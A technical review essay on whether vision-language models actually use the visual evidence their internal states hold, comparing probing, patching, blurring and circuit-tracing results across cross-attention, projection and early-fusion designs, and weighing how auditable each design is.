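Even when researchers know which tokens hold the relevant evidence, the model may answer without using it. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-3B to count things in 197 pairs of pictures. Each pair had an ordinary picture, such as an ostrich, and an edited one with a different correct count, such as an ostrich with three legs. The model counted correctly in 138 of the ordinary pictures but only 6 of the edited ones. Yet for about half of the edited pictures where it gave the familiar number, a probe on its middle layers favoured the correct one.

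Information is *available* if a probe can read it, and *used* if changing it changes the answer. Several recent papers report a wide gap between availability and use in both cross-attention and projection designs. The size of the gap is harder to establish because the papers don't always measure availability and use in comparable ways.

### Reading coordinates from scatter plots

*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* compares the two designs most directly. It introduced FUGU, a set of 3,968 questions about 768 simple scatter plots. Each plot has between 1 and 16 points at whole-number coordinates, and each point has its own combination of shape and colour. The questions ask for the number of points, the position of one, the distance between two, the point with the highest or lowest value, and the mean position.

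The researchers studied one cross-attention model, Llama 3.2 11B, and two projection models, LLaVA-OneVision 7B and InternVL3 14B. Llama answered 55.0% of the questions correctly, LLaVA-OneVision 55.7% and InternVL3 69.3%. All three always counted a single point correctly, but never 16 points.

The researchers first used activation patching inside the vision encoders, copying the states of the patches that contained data points from the run on one plot into the run on another. Patching before the encoder's first layer always switched the answer, but patching in deeper layers worked less often. Swapping a whole layer worked better than swapping either the data-point patches or the remaining patches alone, so all three encoders had spread the evidence beyond the data-point patches.

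Linear probes then recovered the coordinates from the encoders with 100% accuracy in all three models, even for combinations of *x* and *y* that were missing from the probes' training data. The models themselves did much worse when asked to list the coordinates.

| | Llama 3.2 11B | LLaVA-OneVision 7B | InternVL3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion design | cross-attention | projection | projection |
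| Probe on the encoder | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Probe on the prompt's text tokens | rises gradually, jumps after the first cross-attention layer, stays below the encoder | drops sharply and doesn't recover | stays fairly high |
| Coordinates listed correctly | 91% in the simplest plots, 20% in the fullest | 60% at best, 20% in the fullest | nearly all |
| Vision encoder | CLIP-trained, read at several layers | SigLIP, read at its last layer | InternViT, with four extra close-up crops |
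| Language model | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2 | Qwen2.5 |

On this evidence, Llama and LLaVA-OneVision lose the coordinates between the encoder and the text tokens. When the researchers wrote the correct coordinates into the prompt, both models improved on most tasks, although Llama did not improve on questions about distances. InternVL3 loses little at that point and makes its mistakes later. It answered 91.5% of the questions about position correctly, but only 22.0% of the questions about the mean.

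However, the encoder probe takes all 1,601 patches at once, about two million numbers, while the language-model probe takes only the prompt's text tokens, so their scores aren't directly comparable. In LLaVA-OneVision, the coordinates may still be in the image tokens, and Llama can access the image features again with every word it generates. A low score at the text tokens therefore doesn't establish that the model can't access the coordinates.

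The 100% probe scores may also overstate what the encoder contributes. A probe with a separate weight for every patch can find the red square largely by detecting which patch is red. Running the same probe on the raw pixels would show how much of that accuracy depends on the encoder.

The fusion design doesn't predict the scores. Llama and LLaVA-OneVision use different fusion designs but score almost equally, while the two projection models are nearly 14 points apart. The three models also differ in encoder, language model, size and training data. The study therefore supports the claim that a gap can occur in both designs, but not that either design causes it. Training accounts for part of the problem, since fine-tuning on 100,000 examples raised the three models' scores by 18 to 24 points.

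Models may fail to use information even when it is given in plain text. The researchers asked about correlations, clusters, curve types and outliers in harder plots with 16 to 128 points. The models did worse on all four tasks when they were given the correct coordinates as text.

FUGU offers almost nothing on early-fusion designs. Chameleon-7B averaged 7.7% across the five basic tasks, but the researchers did not probe or patch it.

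### Blurring the part that matters

Another way to look for unused evidence is to damage the part of the picture that the question is about. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, did this with six models. For a question about a spoon, the software located the spoon, blurred it and compared the model's next-token probabilities before and after:

$$\text{VSI} = \sum_t p(t) \ln \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

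Here *p*(*t*) is the probability of token *t* with the clear picture and *q*(*t*) is its probability with the blurred one. The score, which Zhang calls the visual sensitivity index, is zero if blurring doesn't change these probabilities. On three benchmarks, between 40% and 97% of questions scored below 0.05, depending on the model and the benchmark. On a fourth, Zhang used only whole-image blur because locating the relevant region in its diagrams was unreliable.

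The top answer can change even when the score is below 0.05. For example, if "blue" falls from 0.55 to 0.45 and "orange" rises from 0.45 to 0.55, the score is only 0.02. So the 40–97% is best read as the share of questions on which blurring the region hardly changed the model's probabilities.

The models did make some use of the pictures. In a sample of 200 questions to Qwen3-VL-8B, 41.5% scored below the threshold when Zhang blurred the relevant region, but only 6% did when the whole image was blurred. Different models also tended to be insensitive on the same questions, with an average rank correlation of 0.40 between models, so the questions and pictures must partly explain the insensitivity.

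Zhang used 83 pictures on which Qwen3-VL-8B had scored below 0.05 to test whether the encoders detected the blur. Probes on each model's encoder distinguished the blurred version from the clear one with 72–79% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The models' top answers changed on only 2–11% of the same pictures. Zhang subtracts the second figure from the first and reports a gap of 66 to 71 percentage points between encoder and language model.

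That subtraction has no clear meaning, because the chance baseline is 50% for one number and zero for the other. More importantly, the probe detects blur, but the question wasn't about blur. A person who sees a slightly blurred spoon will notice the blur and still say there is a spoon. The study offers no evidence that the encoder encoded an answer that the language model failed to give.

#### Is an unchanged answer a mistake?

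Blurring part of an image should not change the answer if enough evidence remains. A blurred spoon may still be recognizable from its outline, or from the bowl and napkin beside it. If the question is whether the picture contains an object that isn't there, "no" remains correct whichever region is blurred.

Zhang's error rates fit this reply. On the POPE benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B made errors on only 10.5% of the fifth of questions where it was least sensitive, and on none of the fifth where it was most sensitive. Low sensitivity therefore went with more errors on POPE. The relation reversed on another benchmark, MMVP, with 15% errors among the least sensitive questions and 25% among the most sensitive.

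Zhou and colleagues tried to make the test stricter by blurring whole pictures in seven steps, until even the outlines of objects disappeared. They counted an answer as unchanged only if it stayed the same at every step. Across twelve benchmarks, 32.2% of answers from Qwen2.5-VL-3B were unchanged, as were 28.7% from the 7B version and 48.1% from LLaVA-1.6-7B.

On RePOPE, a corrected version of POPE, about half the answers never changed, and 93.3% of those were correct, although overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%. Zhou and colleagues treat this as credit for answers that don't respond to visual detail, but a model that based every original answer on the picture could produce similar numbers. Suppose such a model answers questions about 100 clear pictures, half of which contain the object, with 93% accuracy, and answers "no" whenever a picture is blurred. Its original "no" answers, about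 half the total, never change, and about 93% of them are correct. Overall accuracy falls to 50%. Counting how many of the unchanged answers were "no" would help to distinguish the two explanations.

Without an image, the three models still answered 34–38% of the questions correctly, compared with 55–68% with one, so guessing and background knowledge contribute to their scores. Zhou and colleagues also accept that a stable answer can be justified if enough evidence remains.

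### When does the right count reach the answer?

The edited pictures avoid this problem because a third leg changes the correct answer, so an output of "two" is wrong. Zhou and colleagues used these pictures to follow the count through the language model.

They trained a small non-linear probe at each layer to read a number from 1 to 9 off the last token of the prompt, using ordinary pictures that the model had counted correctly. For each pair of ordinary and edited pictures, they subtracted the probe's score for the familiar count from its score for the correct count, and measured how much this margin changed between the two pictures. They did the same with the model's output scores. If the model's answer depends on the count that the probe reads, the two changes should correlate across pairs.

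In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which has 36 layers, probe changes were only weakly linked to output changes until the late layers. A probe change larger by one standard deviation went with an output change of 0.12 in layers 12–23 and 0.88 in layers 24–35. The 7B version and LLaVA-1.6-7B also showed a sustained link only in the later part of the network, starting between 59% and 77% of the way through.

A correlation can't show that the model uses the information, so the researchers also patched the 3B model. They replaced the last token's state in the ordinary run with its state from the edited run, one layer at a time, and measured how far the output margin moved towards the edited count. The shift was 0.067 after layer 26, 0.223 after layer 27, and 0.301 at the end. Almost all of the jump at layer 27 came from that layer's attention step.

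Zhou and colleagues conclude that the evidence influences the output only in the final layers. That holds for the last token's state, but not necessarily for the whole model. Patching that token after the final layer always reproduces the whole difference between the two runs. When the patch is made at an earlier layer, the image tokens still hold the two-legged ostrich, and the last token can read them again afterward. The jump at layer 27 may therefore be where the last token receives a count already computed at other tokens.

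The full shift of 0.301 is also small. It multiplies the odds of the correct count over the familiar one by about 1.35, which will rarely change an answer, so for most of these pictures the experiment is tracing a very weak effect.

Results from ten models support the idea that visual evidence stays outside the last token until late in the network. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, used 493 pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. In the nine models they patched, replacing the last token's state partway through the network with one from a normal picture switched at most 1% of answers to the usual colour. Replacing the states of all tokens switched 60–84%, and most or all of that effect came from the image tokens. These models were therefore using the image tokens on most of the pictures.

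### Errors with the evidence inside

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that linear probes read the banana's colour from early layers about equally well whether the model went on to correctly favour "blue" or wrongly favour "yellow". If the encoder had missed the colour in the failed cases, the probes should have done worse on them. The researchers attribute the failures to a later stage, where visual evidence competes with what the model learned from text. To support this, they report that the final layer's score gap between the two colours predicts success far better than the strength of the visual signal does. But the final layer's scores determine the answer, so this comparison adds little evidence for their explanation.

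In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how many errors are of this kind. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs. At each layer, they converted the object's image tokens into a ranking of vocabulary words and checked whether the correct word, say "red", ranked above the alternatives. A classifier combined the results across layers, and another probe tested whether the model had located the object. The question could not influence the image tokens because it came after the image.

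The probes found the evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Because a probe can guess, the researchers also derived a lower bound on the true share *μ*:

$$\mu \ge 1 - \frac{P(\text{nothing found} \mid \text{error})}{P(\text{nothing found after adding noise} \mid \text{error})}$$

Covering the object with noise simulates missing evidence. The probes found nothing in 15.6% of LLaVA's errors. LLaVA's published bound of about 77% implies that this figure is about 69% after noise, since 1 − 0.156/0.69 ≈ 0.77. Qwen's bound is 61.0%.

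The bound assumes that the probes detect nothing at least as often when the model lacks the evidence as when noise covers the object. This could fail for familiar objects. If the encoder recognizes a banana but misses its colour, "yellow" may still rank above "blue" because bananas are usually yellow. Noise hides the banana as well as its colour, so it removes this clue and makes the probes look more reliable than they are.

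Veikherman and colleagues then raised the attention that text tokens paid to the object at every layer. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probes had detected evidence and 12% of the others. The difference suggests that the probes detect something the model can use. But three quarters of the errors with detected evidence remained, so either they were not caused by too little attention to the object or the probes had overestimated the evidence present in the model.

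#### What a probe adds

Besides finding information that the model does not use, a probe may complete a computation that the model never performs. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) trained probes on tasks in which a model must choose the right items from a grid. The probes identified the items in the correct solution better than they predicted whether the model would answer correctly. The researchers decline to conclude that the model had solved the task internally. A probe trained on the solutions can learn to combine facts that the model leaves separate.

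Only an intervention can settle whether a model uses a signal that probes can read, and interventions show that some of these signals are used. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) tested four models on questions about diagrams of nodes and connecting lines. For each property, it replaced the states from which probes could best read that property with the dataset's average state. Accuracy fell for node colour, node shape and line colour, but changed little or not at all for line direction, which the probes read poorly. Probe results are therefore a reasonable guide to where to intervene.

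### Which designs does the evidence cover?

Llama 3.2 11B is the only cross-attention model in these experiments on internal states. Zhang's six models, from the LLaVA, Qwen and Idefics3 families, are all projection designs, although Qwen3-VL also injects features at deeper layers. Zhou and colleagues studied three models, also projection designs, and patched only one of them.

BLIP-2 and Janus-Pro, two of the ten models that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues studied, also count as projection designs, although they make the set look more varied. The gap is therefore well documented in projection models, but there is only one example of it in the cross-attention design. It remains untested in models trained on images and text from the start.

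### After finding a complete cut

If two pictures produce identical states at a complete cut, no detail that distinguishes them can affect the model's answer. If a probe fails to recover a detail at the cut, that alone does not show that the detail can't affect the answer.

Finding a detail at the cut establishes much less. The encoder features that feed Llama's cross-attention layers contain the coordinates of every point, yet the model lists most of them wrongly in the plots with the most points. An auditor who checked only the cut would have confirmed that the coordinates were available, but not whether the model used them.

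The next step is to change the evidence at the cut in a way that changes the correct answer. For the ostrich, this means replacing the image features with those from the three-legged version and keeping the question the same. If the answer changes from "two" to "three", the model used the number of legs or something else the edit changed. If the answer stays at "two", the leg count did not determine it, even if a probe can read the count from the features. Narrower swaps, such as at one cross-attention layer or for a few text tokens, can then show where the influence fades.

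An auditor should also run this test on correct answers. In 131 of the 138 pairs where Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted the ordinary picture correctly, it gave the same number for the edited picture, where that number was wrong. Most of its correct answers therefore did not depend on the count in the picture, but the accuracy score would not show this. *Ill-Posed by Design* (2026) describes the same problem with estimating an object's size from a photograph, where a correct estimate may come entirely from knowing how large such objects usually are.

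A probe at the cut can still flag answers that should be checked, such as when it decodes three legs and the model outputs "two". If both give two, the answer is probably right, but the agreement doesn't show whether the model counted the legs or relied on what it had learned about ostriches.

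## Do findings from one design hold in another?

An auditor with a new model would like to expect the image to matter at a similar depth as in older models, look for the same heads or tokens, and run the same tools. Broad patterns in the depth at which the image matters hold across several projection models and, on limited evidence, in one cross-attention model. Specific components transfer poorly, and many tools work only if image tokens share a vector space with words.

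### Skipping the early layers

*Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, by Palacios, Basile and colleagues, makes the broadest comparison of depth, with six projection models and the 90B version of Llama 3.2 Vision. In the projection models, the researchers used attention knockout to stop text tokens from attending to image tokens in chosen layers. They also used *layer skipping*, which adds a second change by copying each image token's state from the start of a range of layers to its end:

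$$h_j^{(l')} = h_j^{(l)} \quad \text{for every image token } j$$

The layers in between then neither change the image tokens nor pass anything from them to the text.

Performance here is the average over six benchmarks, scaled so that 1 is the normal model and 0 is the model without image tokens in any layer. When the image tokens skipped the first six layers, the models stayed above 0.9. Performance fell to the level of guessing only when the image tokens skipped about half of the network. When they skipped five layers at a time, performance fell most around layer 8 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, layer 16 in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B and layer 12 in InternVL2-8B. It hardly fell when the skipped layers were at either end of the network.

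Text behaves very differently from images, because performance on language tasks fell almost to chance when text tokens skipped only a few early layers. Earlier work suggests that these layers combine word fragments into words and phrases, a step image tokens don't need because a vision encoder has already processed them.

If that explanation is right, the result should not hold in a model without an encoder, because the model's own early layers have to combine the raw patches. Skipping layers in Gemma 4 12B would test this directly.

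Layers at the same depth can also serve different functions in two projection models. In layers 6 to 12 of LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B, stopping the text from attending to the image did no harm, but freezing the image tokens did. These layers apparently process the image before its information passes to the text. LLaVA-1.5-7B processes the image and passes information to the text at the same time. An auditor who monitored layer 10 would see image information reach the text in LLaVA-1.5 but would probably miss the important transfer in LLaVA-OneVision.

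Palacios and colleagues also tested which layers benefit most from training on images. Fine-tuning only layers 6–16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B gave 98.9% of the score from fine-tuning all 32, while fine-tuning only the other 21 gave 93.7%. For LLaVA-OneVision, layers 8–25 gave 100.4% and an equal number of outer layers gave 98.0%. The advantage was larger on benchmarks that depend more on the image. These results fit the skipping results, but the differences are small, and training a layer can work well even if image information doesn't normally pass to the text there.

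### The test on Llama 3.2 Vision

The researchers left some of the 90B model's 20 cross-attention layers open, closed the rest and compared the scores with the full model's. The table gives each score as a percentage of the full model's, and the layer counts are derived from the positions in the model's configuration file.

| Cross-attention layers left open | Number | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Spatial questions | Overall |
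|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 10 and 65 | 11 | 108.5 | 96.8 | 96.7 | 103.5 |
| All the others | 9 | 34.0 | 45.0 | 50.5 | 39.5 |
| Between 15 and 65 | 10 | 104.1 | 94.3 | 93.6 | 99.8 |
| All the others | 10 | 38.4 | 48.0 | 50.1 | 44.6 |

The bottom two rows are the fairer comparison because each set has ten layers, though the last row lacks results for two of the multiple-choice benchmarks. The gain above 100% comes entirely from multiple-choice questions. On the other tasks, closing the outer layers lowered scores by a few per cent.

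The 39.5% can't be read the same way as the 90% for projection models, because it appears to be a plain ratio to the full score, and a model that made no use of the image would still score above zero. The paper's figures imply that LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B and InternVL2-8B keep between 45% and 52% of their scores on the same seven benchmarks with no image. Llama with only its nine outer cross-attention layers therefore did about as badly as we would expect from a model without the image.

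The outer layers may still be useful in a normal run. With the middle layers closed, the later ones receive text states that never occurred in training.

The projection and Llama experiments both restrict the image's influence to part of the network, and both find that the model doesn't need that influence near the start and the end. But the projection experiments mostly removed layers to test whether they were necessary, while the Llama experiment kept a set of layers to test whether it was sufficient. Skipping layers in a projection model also stops those layers from processing the image tokens, whereas closing a cross-attention layer in Llama only stops the text tokens from attending to the image features.

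The findings agree even though Meta never changed Llama's language weights during training on images, whereas the developers of the projection models fine-tuned theirs. A preference for middle layers therefore doesn't require a language model that has adapted to images. It may come from the way language models organize meaning, with the most abstract information in the middle layers.

Still, this result comes from one cross-attention model, and "between 10 and 65" covers more than half of the network. The result is a reasonable guide to where to look first, but it doesn't justify a cut.

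### Evidence for later layers

Other researchers place the meeting of image and text near the end of the network. Much of the disagreement comes from what they measured.

*Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala et al., 2026) studied PaliGemma-3B, an 18-layer projection model from Google, using 100–200 samples. It argues that the model processes the text first and retrieves visual information only in the final layers. As evidence, it reports that the last token's average attention to an image token stayed below 0.001 through most of the network and peaked at 0.0013 in layer 16, compared with about 0.005 for a text token. But these are averages per token, and the model has 1,024 image tokens, so an average of 0.0005 already adds up to about half of all the attention.

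In their patching experiment, Shanbhag and colleagues inserted states from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17 and measured how much the output probabilities changed using KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. Patching the image tokens gave 0.20 and patching the text tokens gave 34.23. They infer that image tokens hardly change across layers and that the model reads them only at the end. But the small effect could equally mean that the text tokens already hold the needed image information by layer 15, so later image states no longer matter. Consistent with this, the same early image states had a larger effect, 0.89, when inserted into the middle layers.

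The large number for text is also expected, because the text patch included the last token. Overwriting that token's final states with early ones destroys the answer regardless of the image's contribution. Blocking attention to the image in the last three layers would better test late retrieval.

When the researchers switched off the 20 heads that attended most to the image, the share of captions that an AI judge accepted fell from 83% to 66%, but the share of accepted answers to questions stayed at 68%.

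#### When do image tokens resemble text?

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, also arrived at a late layer, but they were measuring something else. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network trained to rewrite a state as a sum of a few items from a long list of features:

$$h \approx b + \sum_k z_k d_k$$

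Here $d_k$ is the direction of feature *k*, $z_k$ is its strength, and *b* is a constant vector. The strength is zero for nearly all features. Each feature ideally stands for something a person can name, such as "clocks".

The researchers connected a frozen CLIP encoder to a frozen Gemma 2 language model with 2 billion parameters and trained only a linear layer between them. Because the language model was unchanged, they could use existing sparse autoencoders trained on its internal states for text. From about layer 18 of 26, these autoencoders reconstructed the image tokens well with few features, and the descriptions of the strongest features matched the picture.

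This identifies the point where image tokens resemble the text states of the same layer, but text tokens may take in the image at a different point. The model also made poor use of images on at least one benchmark. It scored 39.6% on GQA, where Palacios and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 39.1% without any image. It did better on yes-or-no questions about objects, answering 72.6% correctly.

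#### A second look at layer 29?

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Vision Meet Language?*, set the image tokens' states to zero at one layer at a time in seven models and measured accuracy on six benchmarks. Zeroing lowered accuracy most at certain layers within the first 20 and generally had little effect after that. But accuracy dropped again near layer 29 in LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT, InstructBLIP and VIP-LLaVA, though not in the Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL models. Song and colleagues call this late drop a "review" and compare it to a person glancing back at a picture before answering.

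The damage from zeroing image tokens at layer 3 doesn't conflict with the skipping results. Skipping a layer delays the processing of image tokens but leaves their content intact for later layers, while zeroing them at layer 3 destroys that content before the middle layers can use it.

The late drop is harder to explain. If the zeros stay in the residual stream, as the paper's description suggests, zeroing the image tokens at layer 22 also removes anything layer 29 could have read from them. Zeroing at layer 22 should therefore do at least as much harm as zeroing at layer 29, yet it did little. Palacios and colleagues also found that LLaVA-1.5-7B performed almost as well when its image tokens skipped the last layers and the text could not attend to them there. A sudden block of zeros may disturb layer 29 for reasons unrelated to the picture's content. Replacing the tokens at that layer with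 those from another image would settle whether the model uses the image again there.

Reading answers through a model's output step can make image integration appear later than it is, because an intermediate state may contain the answer before it is in the form that step expects. In Palacios and colleagues' models, a linear probe could read the correct option about 40–60% of the way through the layers, with roughly the accuracy of the full model, but the model's own output step could read it only later. The same delay may affect Song and colleagues' result. They made Qwen2.5-VL answer from intermediate layers, found almost no correct answers before layer 18, and took that layer as the point where the model has integrated the image.

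### The same task with different components

An auditor who has found the right depth still has thousands of heads and feed-forward neurons to check. There is evidence against carrying over a list of these components from one setting to another, even within a single model. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) gave three projection models five tasks, each in an image version and a text version. One task was to count the bananas, either in a picture of several objects or in a list such as "car flower banana".

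For each version, the researchers looked for a *circuit*, a small set of components that can perform the task on its own. They estimated how much each component affected the answer, kept the most important ones, and replaced the activations of all the others with those from a prompt with a different answer. They considered the circuit large enough if it still produced more than 80% of the normal difference between the scores of the right and wrong answers. On average, the text circuits contained 7% of the model's components and the image circuits 15%.

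The researchers divided each circuit by position into three parts, one for the data (the picture or the list), one for the words of the question and one for the last token. They then measured overlap on a scale where 0% is what two random circuits would share and 100% means the circuits are identical.

| Part of the circuit | Overlap between image and text versions | Effect of swapping the two versions |
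|---|---|---|
| Data | about 0% | no better than random components |
| Question | 12% | task performance mostly kept |
| Last token | 38% | task performance mostly kept |

The image and text circuits overlapped by 18% on average. The overlap was low even at the question's words, which were almost the same in both versions. Yet the model still did the task when the researchers replaced the question part of either circuit with that of the other, so different components were doing much the same job.

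The correction for chance doesn't show how much two circuits for the same image task would overlap if the researchers found them using different pictures. When several components can do the same job, the search may pick different ones each time. But that would be another reason not to treat a list of components as permanent.

If one model uses such different components for a picture and a list, we have little reason to expect the same heads to matter in two models with different designs. The important heads in BLIP and LLaVA seemed to do different things. The end-of-image token carried most of the information in Chameleon but hardly any in the projection models, and the later entries controlled colour answers in DeepStack but never in Qwen3-VL. A description of what a component does, such as collecting the relevant details at the question's words, is more likely to transfer, and an auditor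 can test it in the new model.

Nikankin and colleagues also found that, in all three models, the image tokens came to resemble the matching text only in the later layers, after information from them had already passed to the question's words. They copied those later image states back into earlier layers and ran the model again. This raised accuracy on the picture versions by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about 32% of the gap to the text versions. They chose the best pair of layers for each case, which may overstate the gain, although the same treatment of text prompts gave smaller gains in 79% of cases.

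The fix has no direct equivalent in Llama 3.2 Vision because that model's image features have no later version to copy back. It would be possible in Chameleon, but image and text states stay separate through the last layer, so the later image states would be no closer to text.

### Tools that read image tokens as words

The *logit lens* is the simplest way to ask what an intermediate state contains. A language model normally multiplies the last layer's state by a matrix *W* to score every word in its vocabulary. The logit lens does this with a state *h* from any layer:

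$$s = W\,N(h)$$

Here *N* is the rescaling the model usually applies before the output. If the highest scores at an image token go to "tower" and "clock", the token probably represents a clock tower.

The matrix only suits states that are close to the form of an output, so the method is least reliable in early layers. In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) instead ran about 3 million picture captions through the language model and stored the states of the caption words at several layers. For each image token, they then looked up the stored states with the highest cosine similarity. An image token for a clock on a tower might match the word "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks", which is more informative than a single word from a vocabulary.

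The LatentLens paper tested three methods on 15 projection models and used GPT-5 to judge whether any of the five best matches for an image token fitted the picture. Averaged over models and layers, LatentLens gave a fitting description for 68% of image tokens, compared with 32% for matching against the model's input vectors for words and 24% for the logit lens. Someone using only the logit lens would have concluded that most image tokens had no readable meaning.

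The choice of language model changed the results even when the encoder and training method stayed the same. Comparing image tokens with input word vectors worked for 34–62% of tokens in models built on OLMo, but for fewer than 20% with Qwen2. LatentLens varied less in these controlled models, but it also gave low scores for some ready-made ones, such as 33–35% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. In a November 2026 update, Krojer and colleagues traced the low scores to a few stored states that were the nearest match for most image tokens, whatever the picture showed. Rescaling each entry of the vectors removed these matches and raised the scores to roughly 50–80%.

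The results also help explain why Venhoff and colleagues found alignment at a late layer. Krojer and colleagues found that image tokens at the input tend to match text states from the middle of the network, often layer 8 or 16, better than those from the early layers. A sparse autoencoder trained on early text states would then reconstruct the image tokens poorly, even though they already have a readable meaning. Neither study tested whether the meaning it found affects the model's answers.

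#### What happens without such tokens?

Llama 3.2 Vision has no image positions in its residual stream, so an auditor cannot apply the logit lens to image tokens. An auditor could instead apply it to the vector that a cross-attention layer adds to a word, because that vector enters the language model's space. The result would show what the word received from the picture as a whole, but it could not label individual patches.

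Chameleon has image positions, but because it learned to predict image codes as well as words, the logit lens would probably return the next image code at those positions. LatentLens could still find the nearest word, but image and text states are so far apart that even this word may be a poor match. The end-of-image token seems a better place to try both methods. Krojer and colleagues did not study models trained on images and text from the start, which they leave to future work.

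### Tracing circuits in Gemma 3

Lenses describe one state at a time, while *circuit tracing* is meant to follow the computation from the image to the answer. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) adapted this method from text models to Gemma-3-4B, a projection model with 34 layers.

They began by replacing each feed-forward network with a *transcoder*. This resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the feed-forward network's output from its input instead of copying a state. At most 48 of its features are active at a token. For a given picture and prompt, the researchers then held the attention weights fixed and calculated how much each active feature contributed to later ones:

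$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the strength of the earlier feature *s*, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the effect of one unit of *s* on the later feature *t*. A feature for the surface of Mars with a strength of 2 and a weight of 0.3 would add 0.6 to a later feature for the word "Mars". People then grouped features with similar functions to make the diagram simpler.

Yang and colleagues found features that combined a visual pattern with its meaning only from about layer 20 onward. In one test, they suppressed the features for Mars and switched on those for Earth, and the model's answer changed to Earth. This is evidence that the chosen features affect the answer. However, they made the change in the model with transcoders, and they judged the outcomes by inspection, so there is no success rate.

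Several obstacles stand in the way of using the method elsewhere:

- Features at image tokens are hard to name. The researchers used attention maps from the vision encoder to see what each token covered, but the maps sometimes missed the relevant region. Gemma also pools 4,096 patches into 256 tokens before the language model receives them.
- Many nearly identical visual features were active at once. The researchers suspect that separate transcoders for each layer can't capture features spread over several layers.
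- Training the transcoders took about 60 hours on eight H100 processors. Collecting examples for the roughly 1,000 features in one diagram took another 20 processor-hours, and people still had to interpret them.
- The study covers one model, and the researchers suspect that its vision encoder and its two-way attention between image tokens made the work harder.

Fixed attention weights also limit what an auditor can learn. The diagram can show what moved from an image token to a word, but not why the word attended to that token.

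In a cross-attention model, the diagram would need links from the image features to the text at every inserted layer. Part of this should be easy, because cross-attention's output depends linearly on the image features when the attention weights are fixed. The inserted feed-forward networks would need their own transcoders. An early-fusion model could use the original layout, but it would need new transcoders trained on its states.

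### When the output breaks the tool

A tool can suit a model's image tokens and still fail because of how the model produces its output. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, studied models that control a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. They inserted sparse autoencoders into the models, so later layers received a reconstruction instead of the original state, and checked whether the robot still completed its task.

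An earlier abstract of the study reports 0% success for discrete action tokens and 99.2% for continuous actions. A model with discrete tokens chooses each movement from 256 numbered steps, much as a language model chooses a word, while a model with continuous actions outputs the size of the movement directly. The full paper adds that inserting an autoencoder at any layer except the last reduced the success rate of OpenVLA, which uses discrete actions, to 0%. Grant and colleagues explain that small reconstruction errors cause the model to choose wrong steps.

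This can't be the whole explanation. Choosing a neighbouring step changes a movement by only about 0.4% of its range, so the errors must land on distant steps or build up over time. The failure also concerns discrete outputs, so it doesn't predict how a model like Chameleon would behave, which reads discrete image tokens but can answer in ordinary text.

The results also depended on how the researchers applied the autoencoders. When they averaged the features over all the action positions, success fell from 81% to 3% in π0.5 and from 80% to 7% in OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with continuous actions. SmolVLA hardly changed (67.2% and 66.4%). But the drop in OpenVLA-OFT disappeared when the researchers added the reconstruction to the original state as a correction instead of replacing the state with it, so the first result alone would have made the drop look like a property of the model.

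The study also makes a rare comparison of one intervention across several ways of joining vision to action. The researchers recorded a model's states during one task and inserted them during another. The robot's movements followed the task the states came from 99.6% of the time in π0.5 and 52.1% of the time in SmolVLA. π0.5 has a separate action network that attends to the vision-language model's tokens at every layer, while SmolVLA's action network alternates between attending to those tokens and attending to its own. The researchers attribute SmolVLA's lower rate to this alternation, although the two models also differ in size and training.

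Even a simple behavioural finding, how much a model needs its instruction, differed between models. On one set of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT, π0.5 and SmolVLA all succeeded at least 89% of the time with the correct instruction. With an empty instruction, their success rates were 96.0%, 31.6% and 0%, respectively. A version of SmolVLA trained for a different set of tasks hardly needed the instruction on the easy ones, succeeding 82% of the time without it and 85% with it. The earlier abstract, based on three models, had concluded that vision "completely dominates language".

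## What does a design that is easier to audit cost?

Since specific components and tools transfer poorly between models, a developer who wants an auditable model could choose a fusion design that makes auditing easier. Cross-attention is the obvious candidate, because closing the gates in its inserted layers keeps all image information out of the answer. Whether a developer would accept it depends on how it affects accuracy, memory use and training.

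### The Idefics2 comparison

In *What matters when building vision-language models?*, Laurençon, Tronchon and colleagues (2024) compared cross-attention with the projection design while developing Idefics2. They averaged scores on four benchmarks covering general questions, text in pictures, outside knowledge and captions. With the language model and vision encoder frozen, cross-attention scored 66.7 and the projection design 60.3. They then trained the language model and vision encoder with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to existing weights. Cross-attention rose only to 67.3, while the projection design reached 69.5.

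The cross-attention model had 1.3 billion more trainable parameters in the frozen test and used 10% more computation to answer, so its lead there may be partly due to its size. It still had more parameters overall in the test it lost. Idefics2 uses the projection design.

An auditor can close the gates to cut off visual input whether or not the language model is frozen. If it is frozen, closing every gate also restores the original model, which gives the auditor a clean reference point. By these figures, freezing lowered the cross-attention model's score by 0.6 points and left it 2.8 points behind the best projection model. But the scores come from 2024 models after only 6,000 training steps, so they are a poor guide to the gaps today.

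### One language model with both designs

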